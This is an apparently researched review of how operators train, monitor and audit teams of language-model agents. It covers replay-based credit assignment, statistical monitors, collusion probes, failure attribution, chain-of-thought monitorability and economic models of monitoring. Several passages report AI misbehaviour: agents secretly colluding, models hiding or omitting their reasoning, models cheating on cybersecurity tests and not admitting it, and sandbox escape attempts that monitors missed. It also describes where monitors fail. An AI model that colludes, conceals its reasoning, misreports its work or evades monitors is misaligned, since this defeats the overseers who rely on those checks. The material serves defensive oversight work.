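| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, team reward | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, full remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

A pair of agents trained with the team reward did worse than one agent trained alone. Removing either of the first two parts of the remedy lowered scores on all four benchmarks tested, so neither part is sufficient on its own. How much each part contributes is uncertain, though, because the drop from 20.0% to 13.3% on one of those benchmarks is a difference of two problems out of 30.

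Other researchers have tried using an AI judge to score individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that if the judge comes from the same model family as the agents, the two can drift together until the judge's scores are no longer informative.

### Replaying a single message

An operator can often replay a language-model team's work from any point, which is an advantage over StarCraft units. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3. It returns to the moment before an agent wrote a message, substitutes several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task a few times after each. Suppose four alternatives lead to correct answers 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the time. The first one's credit is 75% minus the average of the other three, or about +33 percentage points.

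The estimate is unbiased only if the log contains everything that later agents read, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next. If a tool changes a live database that the operator can't restore, the replay no longer gives a valid estimate. Similar replays could help find which agent caused a failure in a running system.

Chen and colleagues measured how reliable this credit is with four alternatives and four continuations of each. They split the continuations in half, ranked the alternatives using each half, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, called the split-half reliability. A value of 1 means the halves always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. In the table, signal is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and noise is the sampling variance of an average over four continuations.

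| Team | Split-half reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 4 agents, two working in parallel | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Chen and colleagues found that credit is harder to measure in larger teams mainly because the signal shrinks. Between two agents and ten, the signal fell to about a twenty-fifth of its size, while the noise roughly doubled. They derived a formula for the noise that depends on the number of alternatives and continuations and on how much the final results vary, but has no term for the number of agents. The observed noise stayed between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction in all six teams.

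The other figures support this. Each half averages two continuations, so its noise is twice the figure in the table, and the expected reliability is signal/(signal + 2 × noise). Reliability would be 0.44 with the two-agent team's signal and the ten-agent team's noise, but only 0.06 with the ten-agent team's signal and the two-agent team's noise.

The signal is small partly because every measurement concerns the team's first message. In the team of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and nine others can correct whatever it writes, so its wording hardly matters. Matching the two-agent team's reliability would take about 230 continuations of each alternative instead of four, just to rank messages of nearly equal value. A later agent in the same team might have far more influence, so the result doesn't show that credit assignment fails throughout large teams. Team size alone may not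 explain the decline either, because the first agent's job differed between teams.

Estimating credit by replaying was much more accurate than predicting it with a trained critic. In the two-agent team, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a more precise reference that used 16 new continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. The critic was still less accurate than C3 when trained on four times as much data.

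The experiments also tested deleting an agent's message instead of replacing it. Deletion shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But the shift varies from point to point, which can distort comparisons between agents. A neutral placeholder worked no better than deletion.

Two-agent teams trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same score. Both methods limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the larger gain under the 512-token limit may therefore have come from learning to finish within it. C3 also used fewer training tokens than the alternatives, including 37% fewer than a method with a central critic, because it regenerates only the messages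 after the one it is testing.

### Three kinds of variance

Better credit assignment reduces the variance of the learning signal, which is how much the credit for an action changes when the agent repeats it in the same situation. This differs from the variance across training runs, which is how much finished teams differ when trained from different random starting points, and from the variance of a finished team's results, which is how much its performance changes from one attempt to the next.

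One of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that variation between evaluations can be a misleading guide to variation between training runs. Under the 2,048-token limit, the method with a single score for every message broke down late in training, and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.9%. Five evaluations of the resulting team had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. This small spread gave no indication of how often training would break down, since each method had only one training run under that limit.

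A less noisy learning signal also does not always make training runs more alike. In the StarCraft battle with five marines, the separate learners won less often than COMA, but their interval was ±2 points and COMA's was ±5, which implies that their training runs differed less. With the 512-token limit, the standard deviations across five runs were 0.6 points for C3, 0.4 for the single shared score and 0.9 for the central critic. None of these differences is significant on a standard one-sided test, which with five runs each would require one variance to be more than six times another.

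The kind of variance that matters to an operator depends on whether the deployed teams come from the same training run. If the operator trains one billing team and deploys a thousand copies, a bad training run affects every copy in the same way. If a thousand customers each train their own team, variation between training runs becomes between-team variance.

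## What per-agent and system-wide monitors can detect

An operator can use monitoring to detect problems in a running team of agents. A monitor here is a program, an AI model or a person that reads records of the agents' work and raises an alarm. Agents may behave differently if they know they are monitored, but an alarm can be useful even if their behavior doesn't change.

Suppose 16 agents each produce a daily reading, such as the number of required checks they skipped, and normal readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a change to the shared instructions makes every agent slightly careless and raises each reading by 0.5, no single reading stands out (z = 0.5). But the total rises by 8, and its normal standard deviation is √16 = 4, so z = 2. If instead one agent goes badly wrong and its reading rises by 3, the change is clear in that agent's own reading (z = 3) but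 not in the total (z = 3/4 = 0.75).

Testing many agents also produces more false alarms. If an operator tests each of 20 independent agents at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To bring that chance back to 1%, the operator must raise the threshold for each agent from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations, and the test then usually misses an agent that is off by 3. The table compares the two monitors for the team of 16 when each gives a false alarm on 1% of normal days.

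| What goes wrong | Chance of an alarm from the 16 readings | Chance of an alarm from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent drifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 5% | 37% |
| One agent is off by 3 standard deviations | 42% | 6% |

The total detects shared drift well only if the agents' normal variations are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, the standard deviation of the total rises from 4 to 11.7, so the same drift gives a z of only about 0.7. But correlation makes a single faulty agent easier to find if the operator compares agents with one another, because much of the noise is common to all of them and cancels out. An agent that is off by 3 is 4.1 standard deviations from the average of the other 15, compared with 2.9 if the agents are independent. Shared drift also cancels out in this comparison, so the comparison can't detect it.

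Sometimes the trouble affects a few agents. If four of the 16 independent agents are each 2 standard deviations too high, z is 2 for each of the four and also for the total. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted a scan statistic to this problem, a method that compares every possible group of suspects with everyone else. For a group of k agents out of n, it calculates

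S = (group average − average of the others)/√(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

For the four faulty agents, this gives a z of 2/√(1/4 + 1/12) = 3.5. Searching many groups requires a higher threshold, so the advantage over a z of 2 is smaller than it looks.

### Faults of one agent and faults between agents

A wrong calculation or a neglected check is one agent's error, so that agent's record is the place to look for it. On the billing team, a log of test runs shows whether the reviewer ran any tests. It can be harder to recognise that an agent has quietly given up. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs, each by a single customer-service agent, and 64 of the runs succeeded. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. A score of 0.5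 is no better than guessing.

Counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.72. A monitor that measured how far the model's internal activations were from those in successful runs reached 0.79. An AI judge that read the transcript scored 0.43 and labelled 99% of runs as failures. Successful and abandoned runs could end with the same polite handover to a human, and only the customer database showed the difference. Naagarajan and Streif tried only one judge with one prompt, but they cite another study in which none of five judges exceeded 0.65 with any of five prompting strategies.

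Other faults appear only in how the agents interact. In a cascade, the searcher fetches an outdated manual, the coder follows it correctly, and the reviewer checks the patch against the same manual. In a loop, the reviewer keeps asking for a change and the coder keeps sending back much the same patch. Each message may look reasonable on its own. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) find cascades by tracing which steps used information from earlier ones, and loops by looking for repeated exchanges that make no progress. Both methods need the agents' records merged into a single ordered record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which coordination breakdowns and poor system design did as much harm as individual model errors.

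Monitoring individual and team averages can miss two agents starting to copy each other, because those averages may all stay the same while the correlation between the two agents rises from 0 to 0.5. An operator who tests that correlation at the 1% level needs about 36 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A team of 20 has 190 pairs, so testing all of them at that level would produce about two false alarms on average.

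### Detecting collusion

Agents collude when they secretly work together towards something the operator has not approved. Mohsin and Rahman tested monitors on simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 episodes, one or more members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the option the evidence did not support. In 412 of these episodes, all the instructed members voted for that option.

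Several of the monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it writes. Earlier studies had reported AUROCs close to 1 for detecting collusion with probes. Mohsin and Rahman found three pitfalls in such evaluations.

Collusion is easier to detect after the vote because the votes themselves reveal it. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model, but it could not be applied before the vote. Two AI judges that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it.

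Earlier evaluations also compared two groups of agents, one with instructions to collude and one without. Mohsin and Rahman added a third group, which received the instructions and refused. A probe trained by the published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46), and their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A stronger probe, trained on examples that included refusers, separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the model's input. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the instructions, so its output is weak evidence of whether an agent followed them.

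A probe may catch more collusion attempts than text monitors because the text contains little evidence, rather than because the probe is better at detecting collusion from the same evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of other episodes.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
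|---|---|
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Classifier that reads members' public positions | 5% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Better of two AI judges | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

In Mohsin and Rahman's results, four text monitors caught more attempts than the reader of public positions, which the paper treats as an upper bound for text monitors. The bound applies only to what a monitor can learn from the positions members take, and the wording of their messages evidently contains other clues.

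A probe that recognises instructions is still useful if the operator can't see them, for example when they are hidden in a document the agent was asked to read. It would be less useful for catching an agent that decides to collude on its own. On another study's episodes, where collusion arose without instructions, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which operators who rent a closed model don't have.

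Alarm thresholds transfer poorly. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, the probe that had caught 86% almost always scored those agents as more suspicious than honest ones, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs. An operator would need to reset the threshold using records of normal operation from its own system.

The scan statistic was best at identifying the colluders, and typically found the exact group. This result mostly reflected which agents had received the instructions. Taking the highest individual score worked better for raising an alarm, catching 86% of attempts compared with 76% for the scan.

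If one episode in 1,000 involves collusion, a monitor that detects 86% of collusion and has a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Its alarms can help people decide which episodes to review, but they are weak grounds for punishing an agent.

### Lessons from cartel enforcement

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes adapting the methods that authorities use against human cartels. Electricity regulators, for example, screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns and then investigate those cases. An operator could similarly use overseer agents with no stake in the team's reward, and audit some runs at random as well as those that trigger an alarm.

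Authorities also offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest exempting the first agent that reports collusion from penalties, or rewarding separate whistleblower agents. Either approach works only if penalties and rewards influence the agents. It also needs a way to check reports, because an agent might learn to make false ones.

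Another proposal, from Idowu and colleagues, is to give agents only delayed or aggregate information about their peers, because cartel members find it easier to stick to an agreement when they can check on one another. The overseer can still keep individual records, but the restriction also makes legitimate cooperation harder and is mostly untested in working teams.

Agents can behave similarly without colluding. The 18 agents in Anthropic's experiment that chose the same branch name didn't need to agree on it. Idowu and colleagues recommend replaying suspicious episodes with communication reduced or removed. If the agents still act alike, a shared model or shared information is a more likely explanation than collusion.

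### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Failure attribution means finding what to fix after a failed run, and it resembles credit assignment in training. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which Liao and colleagues define as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, has human labels for this step and the agent responsible. Naagarajan and Streif give the original step-level accuracy as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

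Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of runs in the harder part of the data, but the right step in only 6.9%. Those runs involved 5.7 agents on average, so guessing would name the right agent roughly 18% of the time. When GPT-4o named the right agent, it still chose the wrong step in nearly nine out of ten cases. With such evidence, an operator might replace the right agent but would struggle to correct its instructions.

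Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on failures with known causes, that beat much larger general models by up to 18 percentage points. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 50.0% in identifying the step, after filtering irrelevant details out of the logs. Liao and colleagues improved on the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 and 4.40 points on the two parts of Who&When. These parts have only 58 and 126 runs, so the gains amount to about two runs and five or six runs. Their method also relies on a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, rather than replaying the run.

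The labels are another problem. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of their failures the agent gave up, and the point where it stopped was labelled as the cause. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A high score can therefore reflect how people labelled the data more than how well a method finds causes. On 126 Who&When runs, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 4.8% to 45.2%, compared with 11.9% for random guessing, so some methods did worse than guessing.

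*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by replaying successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution is nearly solved for the benchmark's single-agent runs, so researchers now use its multi-agent runs as the harder test. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and many real failures have no single cause.

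### What operators record

The tracing tools from OpenAI and OpenTelemetry described earlier can record each agent's name, model, token use and calls, but finding causes requires more than that. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which full records, including what each agent had read, improved attribution by up to 76.5% over records of outputs alone. Without a record of what the coder read, an operator can't tell whether the coder misread a good manual or followed a bad one. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' actions, their messages with times and routes, and everything they read from or write to memory.

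*What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises what AI developers have disclosed about system-wide monitoring. OpenAI uses a frontier model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and reviews arrive about 30 minutes later. Anthropic uses several layers of automated review, after which people read roughly 30 summaries a week. Both companies review sessions after they end, so a warning can arrive when the code is already in use.

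Monitoring each agent separately can miss interactions between agents, even if each monitor works perfectly. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give the example of one agent whose work triggers another's, where each agent's display shows its own tool calls but none shows the full chain. The example comes from a list of threats that they compiled with the help of AI, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. On the billing team, the searcher's log might show a successful download and the reviewer's log a passed test. The operator would have to link the two entries to discover that both agents used the same outdated manual.

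Joining all the records produces so much data that it is hard to analyse. Inc. Russia reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of three independent auditors of an incident involving about 12,000 agents, found it impossible to analyse the data without AI.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by researchers from several leading AI developers, called this a unique opportunity for safety. Early tests gave some reassurance that models could not easily control their written reasoning. In an OpenAI study described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 models followed instructions about the form or content of their reasoning in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

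By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that this evidence was getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are declining, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Sparse reasoning was already a poor sign of loafing in Shehata and Li's tests, and this result makes it less reliable still. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to leave content out, these tests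 don't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

Showing a monitor an agent's reasoning can make it miss more violations. In an AISI simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of cases or explain why detection got worse. AISI raises the possibility that related models share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

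Asking agents what they did is not a dependable substitute for monitoring them. AISI ran five models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated in some of them. When asked afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, also found that agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint result had little connection with how much they had adjusted to their partners. That study covered only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

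Records of actions have limits too. A monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running agents, according to 凤凰网. It missed less than 15% of earlier models' attempts. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an escape without an alarm. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

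## How a monitoring design is chosen

Reading agents' records takes time and tokens, so an operator has to decide how much to monitor and which agents to monitor. Both decisions depend on the size of the team and on what each agent gains when the work succeeds. Several economic models therefore treat these choices together.

### Team size and noise

In Ray's model, an overseer who sees only a noisy total for the whole team chooses both the number of agents and their reward. The noise has variance G(n)σ², where n is the number of agents and G grows faster than in proportion to n. Ray's reason is that larger teams are harder to assess. As in the earlier bonus model, c sets the cost of effort, r measures risk aversion, and pay rises by a fixed rate, here called b, for each unit of the measured total. If a unit of output is worth 1, the best rate for a given team size is the earlier formula with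 a larger noise term:

b = 1/(1 + rcG(n)σ²).

The surplus at that rate is nb/(2c). An extra agent adds output but also makes the total noisier, which lowers the best rate for everybody. The two effects balance where

nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²),

with G′(n) as the rate at which G grows. If G(n) = n², the left side is n², so the best team size is 1/√(rcσ²). At rcσ² = 0.02 this is about seven agents, with a reward rate of 0.5. If the noise variance doubles, the best size falls to five and the rate stays at 0.5. The table sets c = 1.

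| Agents | Best rate, rcσ² = 0.02 | Surplus | Best rate, rcσ² = 0.04 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If the noise doubles, an overseer who keeps seven agents has to cut the rate to 0.34, and the surplus is 1.18. Dropping to five agents raises the surplus by only 6%, to 1.25, so a slightly wrong team size does little harm.

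Ray proves that the best rate is independent of noise only if G(n) = Anᵞ, in which case the rate is (γ − 1)/γ. For other functions that meet Ray's conditions, the rate still changes less with noise than it would in a team of fixed size.

The n² case assumes that measurement errors are perfectly correlated across agents, for example because one faulty test suite misjudges everyone's work in the same way. If the errors are independent, G(n) = n and every extra agent raises the surplus, so only shared errors limit team size in this version of the model. With a correlation of ρ between errors, the best size is 1/√(ρrcσ²). At ρ = 0.25, that gives 14 agents at the lower noise level and 10 at the higher one, and the best rate barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.43.

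Ray assumes that the agents are identical, dislike risk and respond to pay. He argues that an AI agent might dislike risk because a very low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut it down. Without risk aversion, nothing in the model limits the team's size. Ray also states without proof that the results hold when pay depends on individual signals, which would require each agent's signal to become noisier as the team grows. The paper has no empirical tests, and its simulations only plot the formulas. Still, it suggests an option that an operator could easily overlook, shrinking the team instead of paying for better monitoring.

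### When a supervising agent is worth its cost

Ray then adds a supervising agent that chooses how much to monitor. Each unit of monitoring costs k, and m units divide the noise variance by m. Monitoring doesn't raise the supervisor's expected pay, so Ray ties that pay to the same noisy total. A supervisor that dislikes risk will then monitor to steady its own pay, which also steadies the workers' pay.

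The table applies Ray's formulas to a team of seven with G(n) = n², c = 1 and k = 0.1.

| Noise (rσ²) | Surplus without supervisor | Surplus with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.77 | 2.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The supervisor has almost nothing to remove when there is very little noise, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor and compensating it for the risk in its own pay costs more than the monitoring saves.

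If the overseer can also change the team's size, adding a supervisor is worthwhile in this example only if doing so more than doubles the best team size. At rσ² = 0.02 and k = 0.2, the best size grows from about 7 agents to about 16, but the surplus rises only from 1.77 to 1.95. The model does not include a fixed cost of adding an agent, and a cost of just over 0.02 per agent would cancel that gain.

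An operator that runs its own supervisor may not need to pay it a share. Instructing it to check may be enough, although some senior agents followed vague majorities despite being told to check.

### Dividing agents into monitored groups

An overseer who can't monitor every agent individually can divide the team into groups and monitor each group. Halac and colleagues study how to form the groups when each signal shows only whether all the agents in a group completed their tasks. The earlier coder and reviewer example fits their model if each agent succeeds with probability 0.8 when it works and 0.4 when it shirks, and effort costs 1.

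Suppose there are four such agents. If full effort only has to be a stable outcome, the expected bonus is 2 per agent, however the overseer groups them. Making full effort the only stable outcome in a group requires larger total bonuses, because the overseer has to rank the agents. The top agent must find effort worthwhile even if all the others shirk, the next one even if only the top agent works, and so on. Each groupmate that might shirk halves the effect of an agent's own effort on the group's success, so it doubles the necessary bonus. In a group of four, the expected bonuses are 16, 8, 4 and 2, from the top agent down.

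| Monitored groups | Expected total if effort is one stable outcome | Expected total if effort is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 8 | 30 |
| Three and one | 8 | 16 |
| Two and two | 8 | 12 |
| Each agent alone | 8 | 8 |

Because the cost rises steeply with group size, groups should be as equal in size as possible. Each should also mix agents with low and high effort costs. If effort costs two agents 1 each and the other two 2 each, pairing each low-cost agent with a high-cost one brings the total to 16, compared with 18 for pairing like with like. The low-cost agent takes the top rank, where covering the risk is cheapest, and its partner can then rely on it. Halac and colleagues find that high-cost agents should tend to be in smaller groups if the way the work fits together rules out such pairs.

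Random checks could do even better. The overseer could promise to pick one of the four agents at random and give it a reward of 10 if its own task succeeded. Working raises an agent's expected reward by 0.25 × 10 × 0.4 = 1, which is enough to offset its effort whatever the others do, and the expected total reward is again 8. Halac and colleagues doubt that this is practical for firms, because the overseer must either set up the measurement after people have worked or hide whom it is measuring. An operator of AI agents can measure after the work fairly easily by storing every log and then choosing which one to examine.

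### Why identical agents may need different monitoring

Camboni and Porcellacchia (2025) conclude in *Monitoring Team Members* that a firm with both individual and team signals may do best to ignore one of them for some of its workers. Their result applies to a firm that wants everyone to work even if the workers don't trust one another.

Suppose the overseer of the coder and reviewer also has a signal of each agent's effort that is right 80% of the time. If each agent expects the other to work, the cheapest bonus that motivates both is paid to an agent only when the patch works and that agent's signal is good. It costs 1.14 per agent on average. Under this bonus, however, an agent that expects its partner to shirk would shirk too. The overseer has three ways to guarantee effort.

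| What the bonuses depend on | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Own signal and working patch for both agents, with a higher bonus for one | 3.43 |
| Own signal only, for both agents | 2.67 |
| Own signal only for one agent, own signal and working patch for the other | 2.48 |

The cheapest way to guarantee that both agents work is to make one agent's pay independent of whether the patch works, even though a working patch is evidence that this agent worked. That agent then works regardless of what it expects its partner to do, so the partner can rely on it without being paid extra.

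The overseer should also monitor one agent more closely than the other. Raising the accuracy of an agent's individual signal from 80% to 90% saves 0.21 if that agent's pay depends on the signal alone, but only 0.08 for the other agent. The agents are identical, so either one can be chosen for closer monitoring.

Camboni and Porcellacchia also consider workers who can make their own effort easier or harder to monitor. If they all trust one another, workers prefer to be hard to monitor, because the firm must then pay them more. Without trust, and with strong enough complementarity, they compete for the better-paid positions by making themselves easier to monitor. They end up earning no more than they would in a trusting team.

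As evidence, Camboni and Porcellacchia cite a 2019 survey of American firms with variable pay, in which about 90% used individual bonuses and only 28% used team bonuses. This could be because trust is low, or because individual bonuses are easier to explain to staff.

An operator of AI agents can test whether trust is a problem before choosing a design to address it. The operator can tell the reviewer agent that the coder agent has done nothing, then record whether the reviewer still runs the tests.

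### Letting teammates replace the overseer

Gershkov and Winter found that peer monitoring can replace the overseer's monitoring when efforts complement each other, and the coder and reviewer example also shows how. Suppose the overseer sees only whether the patch works, but the reviewer sees whether the coder worked before deciding whether to work itself. With a bonus of 3.13, the reviewer works if the coder did and shirks otherwise. If the coder shirks, the chance of a working patch therefore falls from 0.64 to 0.16 instead of 0.32, so a bonus of 2.08 is enough to keep the coder working.

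The case is different when two agents search for the same document, because one success is enough. If one agent idles, the other has more reason to look, so being seen doesn't discipline the idle agent, and peer monitoring can't replace the overseer's. Gershkov and Winter also find that the overseer should monitor more closely when efforts are complements, so the teams that gain most from peer monitoring also need the most monitoring overall. For the billing team, the operator can turn the reviewer's response into a rule by telling the reviewer to return any patch that arrives without test results.

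*Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the option to monitor is enough to deter shirking. The overseer offers an ordinary bonus for success and a large extra bonus for proof that a teammate shirked, but pays both only if the project succeeds. Suppose the ordinary bonus for the coder and reviewer is 3.23, the reporting bonus is 11, and monitoring costs 0.1 and finds proof of shirking half the time. The table shows an agent's expected payoff.

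| What the agent does | If its partner works | If its partner shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Works without monitoring | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| Works and monitors | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| Shirks without monitoring | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Shirks and monitors | 0.93 | 1.30 |

If an agent suspects its partner of shirking, its best choice is to work and monitor, because it collects the reporting bonus only if the patch works. If it trusts its partner to work, its best choice is to work without monitoring. Working is therefore better than shirking whatever an agent believes, so both agents work and neither has a reason to monitor. The expected total is 4.13, compared with 6 for guaranteeing effort through success bonuses alone. If the overseer paid for reports even when the project failed, an agent with a shirking partner would do best to shirk too and report the partner.

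The scheme needs proof of shirking that agents can't forge. Without it, rewarding accusations could be dangerous, as the kitchen agents that blamed teammates for ordinary delays suggest. The closer the ordinary bonus is to the minimum, the larger the reporting bonus must be, and the agents must believe that the overseer would pay it. Agents that learn by trial and error would encounter the reporting bonus only in runs where a teammate shirked, so an operator might have to plant some shirkers during training. Park and Song report no experiment, and the closest evidence comes from a design with no reporting bonus, in which Sonntag and Zizzo found that people kept working when teammates could check on them, even though almost nobody checked.

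### What people choose when they can decide

Grosse and colleagues let teams choose between monitoring themselves and hiring a specialist. Each of a team's five members had 10 tokens a round, and the experimenters tripled whatever they put into a joint project. If enough members paid for monitoring, half or all of the proceeds went to members in proportion to their contributions. Otherwise, everyone got an equal share. A specialist could buy the monitoring instead, in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

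If everyone contributed fully, a member would earn 29 or 30 tokens under peer monitoring and 22.5 under a specialist. If monitoring failed and nobody contributed, a member would earn about 10. In the main treatments, where monitoring cost members 1 token each, teams chose the specialist in 1 of 72 votes. Teams that monitored themselves bought enough monitoring 93% of the time.

A purely selfish member should pay for monitoring only if there would be too little without that payment, so in theory members could free-ride severely on monitoring itself. But a wasted payment cost 1 token and a failure of monitoring could cost about 20, which may be why many members paid even when their payment was unnecessary. In the rounds before the votes, specialists provided enough monitoring 82.5% of the time, compared with 95% for peers.

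Self-monitoring held up less well when Grosse and colleagues tripled its price for members. It held up worst when they changed the rules so that paying for monitoring was never in a member's selfish interest. Under those rules it failed in many teams, which then began to turn to the specialist. Alchian and Demsetz's account of why firms have bosses therefore fits the teams in which self-monitoring was expensive or unstable.

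A monitor who can set its own reward creates a further problem. In *Limiting the Leader*, Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022) gave one member of each four-person team the power to replace equal sharing with sharing in proportion to contributions. This leader could also claim part of the team's revenue before the others received anything. When monitoring was free, just under half of the leaders raised contributions towards the maximum. When monitoring cost 20 tokens, less than a quarter of the teams succeeded, mainly because many leaders rarely paid for it.

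Contributions collapsed when leaders claimed more than a fair share, even with monitoring in place. In a third treatment without a leader, proportional sharing began automatically once revenue covered the same cost of 20, and contributions rose quickly towards the maximum. That treatment changed two things at once, but its results suggest that the leader's freedom to take more was a bigger obstacle than the cost of monitoring.

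An operator can avoid this conflict by fixing a supervising agent's reward in advance or giving it no stake in the proceeds. It is unknown whether language-model workers would withhold effort in response to an unfair claim.

### When the spread should decide

When two monitoring designs have the same average output, the better one depends on how the operator uses the teams' outputs. Suppose there are five independent teams, each with an expected output of 10, and the variance between teams is 25 under one design and 60 under the other. These variances are close to the earlier figures for four-agent teams with correlations of 0 and 0.5. If outputs are normally distributed, the expected worst and best of the five are 1.16 standard deviations below and above the mean.

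| | Variance 25 | Variance 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worst of five | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Expected average of five | 10 | 10 |
| Expected best of five | 15.8 | 19.0 |

If the teams form a chain whose output is set by its weakest team, the low-variance design is much better, and the high-variance design would need a mean about 3.2 higher to match it. If the five teams attempt the same problem and the operator keeps the best result, the high-variance design is better by the same amount. If the operator adds up the outputs, the expected total is 50 under either design, and variance matters only to someone who dislikes an unpredictable total.

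Real outputs may be far from normally distributed, especially if feedback pushes each team towards full cooperation or none, as it may have done in Croson's groups. If each team produces either 20 or nothing with equal probability, a chain of five works 3% of the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time.

To keep the best result, the operator must also be able to recognise it. If the operator's test has an error variance of 60, the expected quality of the top-scoring result falls from 19.0 to 16.4 under the high-variance design and from 15.8 to 13.2 under the low-variance one. The high-variance design is still better by about 3.2. But if some teams can cheat on the test, more attempts also make the operator more likely to pick a cheater.

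### Questions for a designer, in order

The order of the questions matters because a good answer to a later one can't make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, a carefully chosen reward does harm if the signal it is based on credits the wrong agent.

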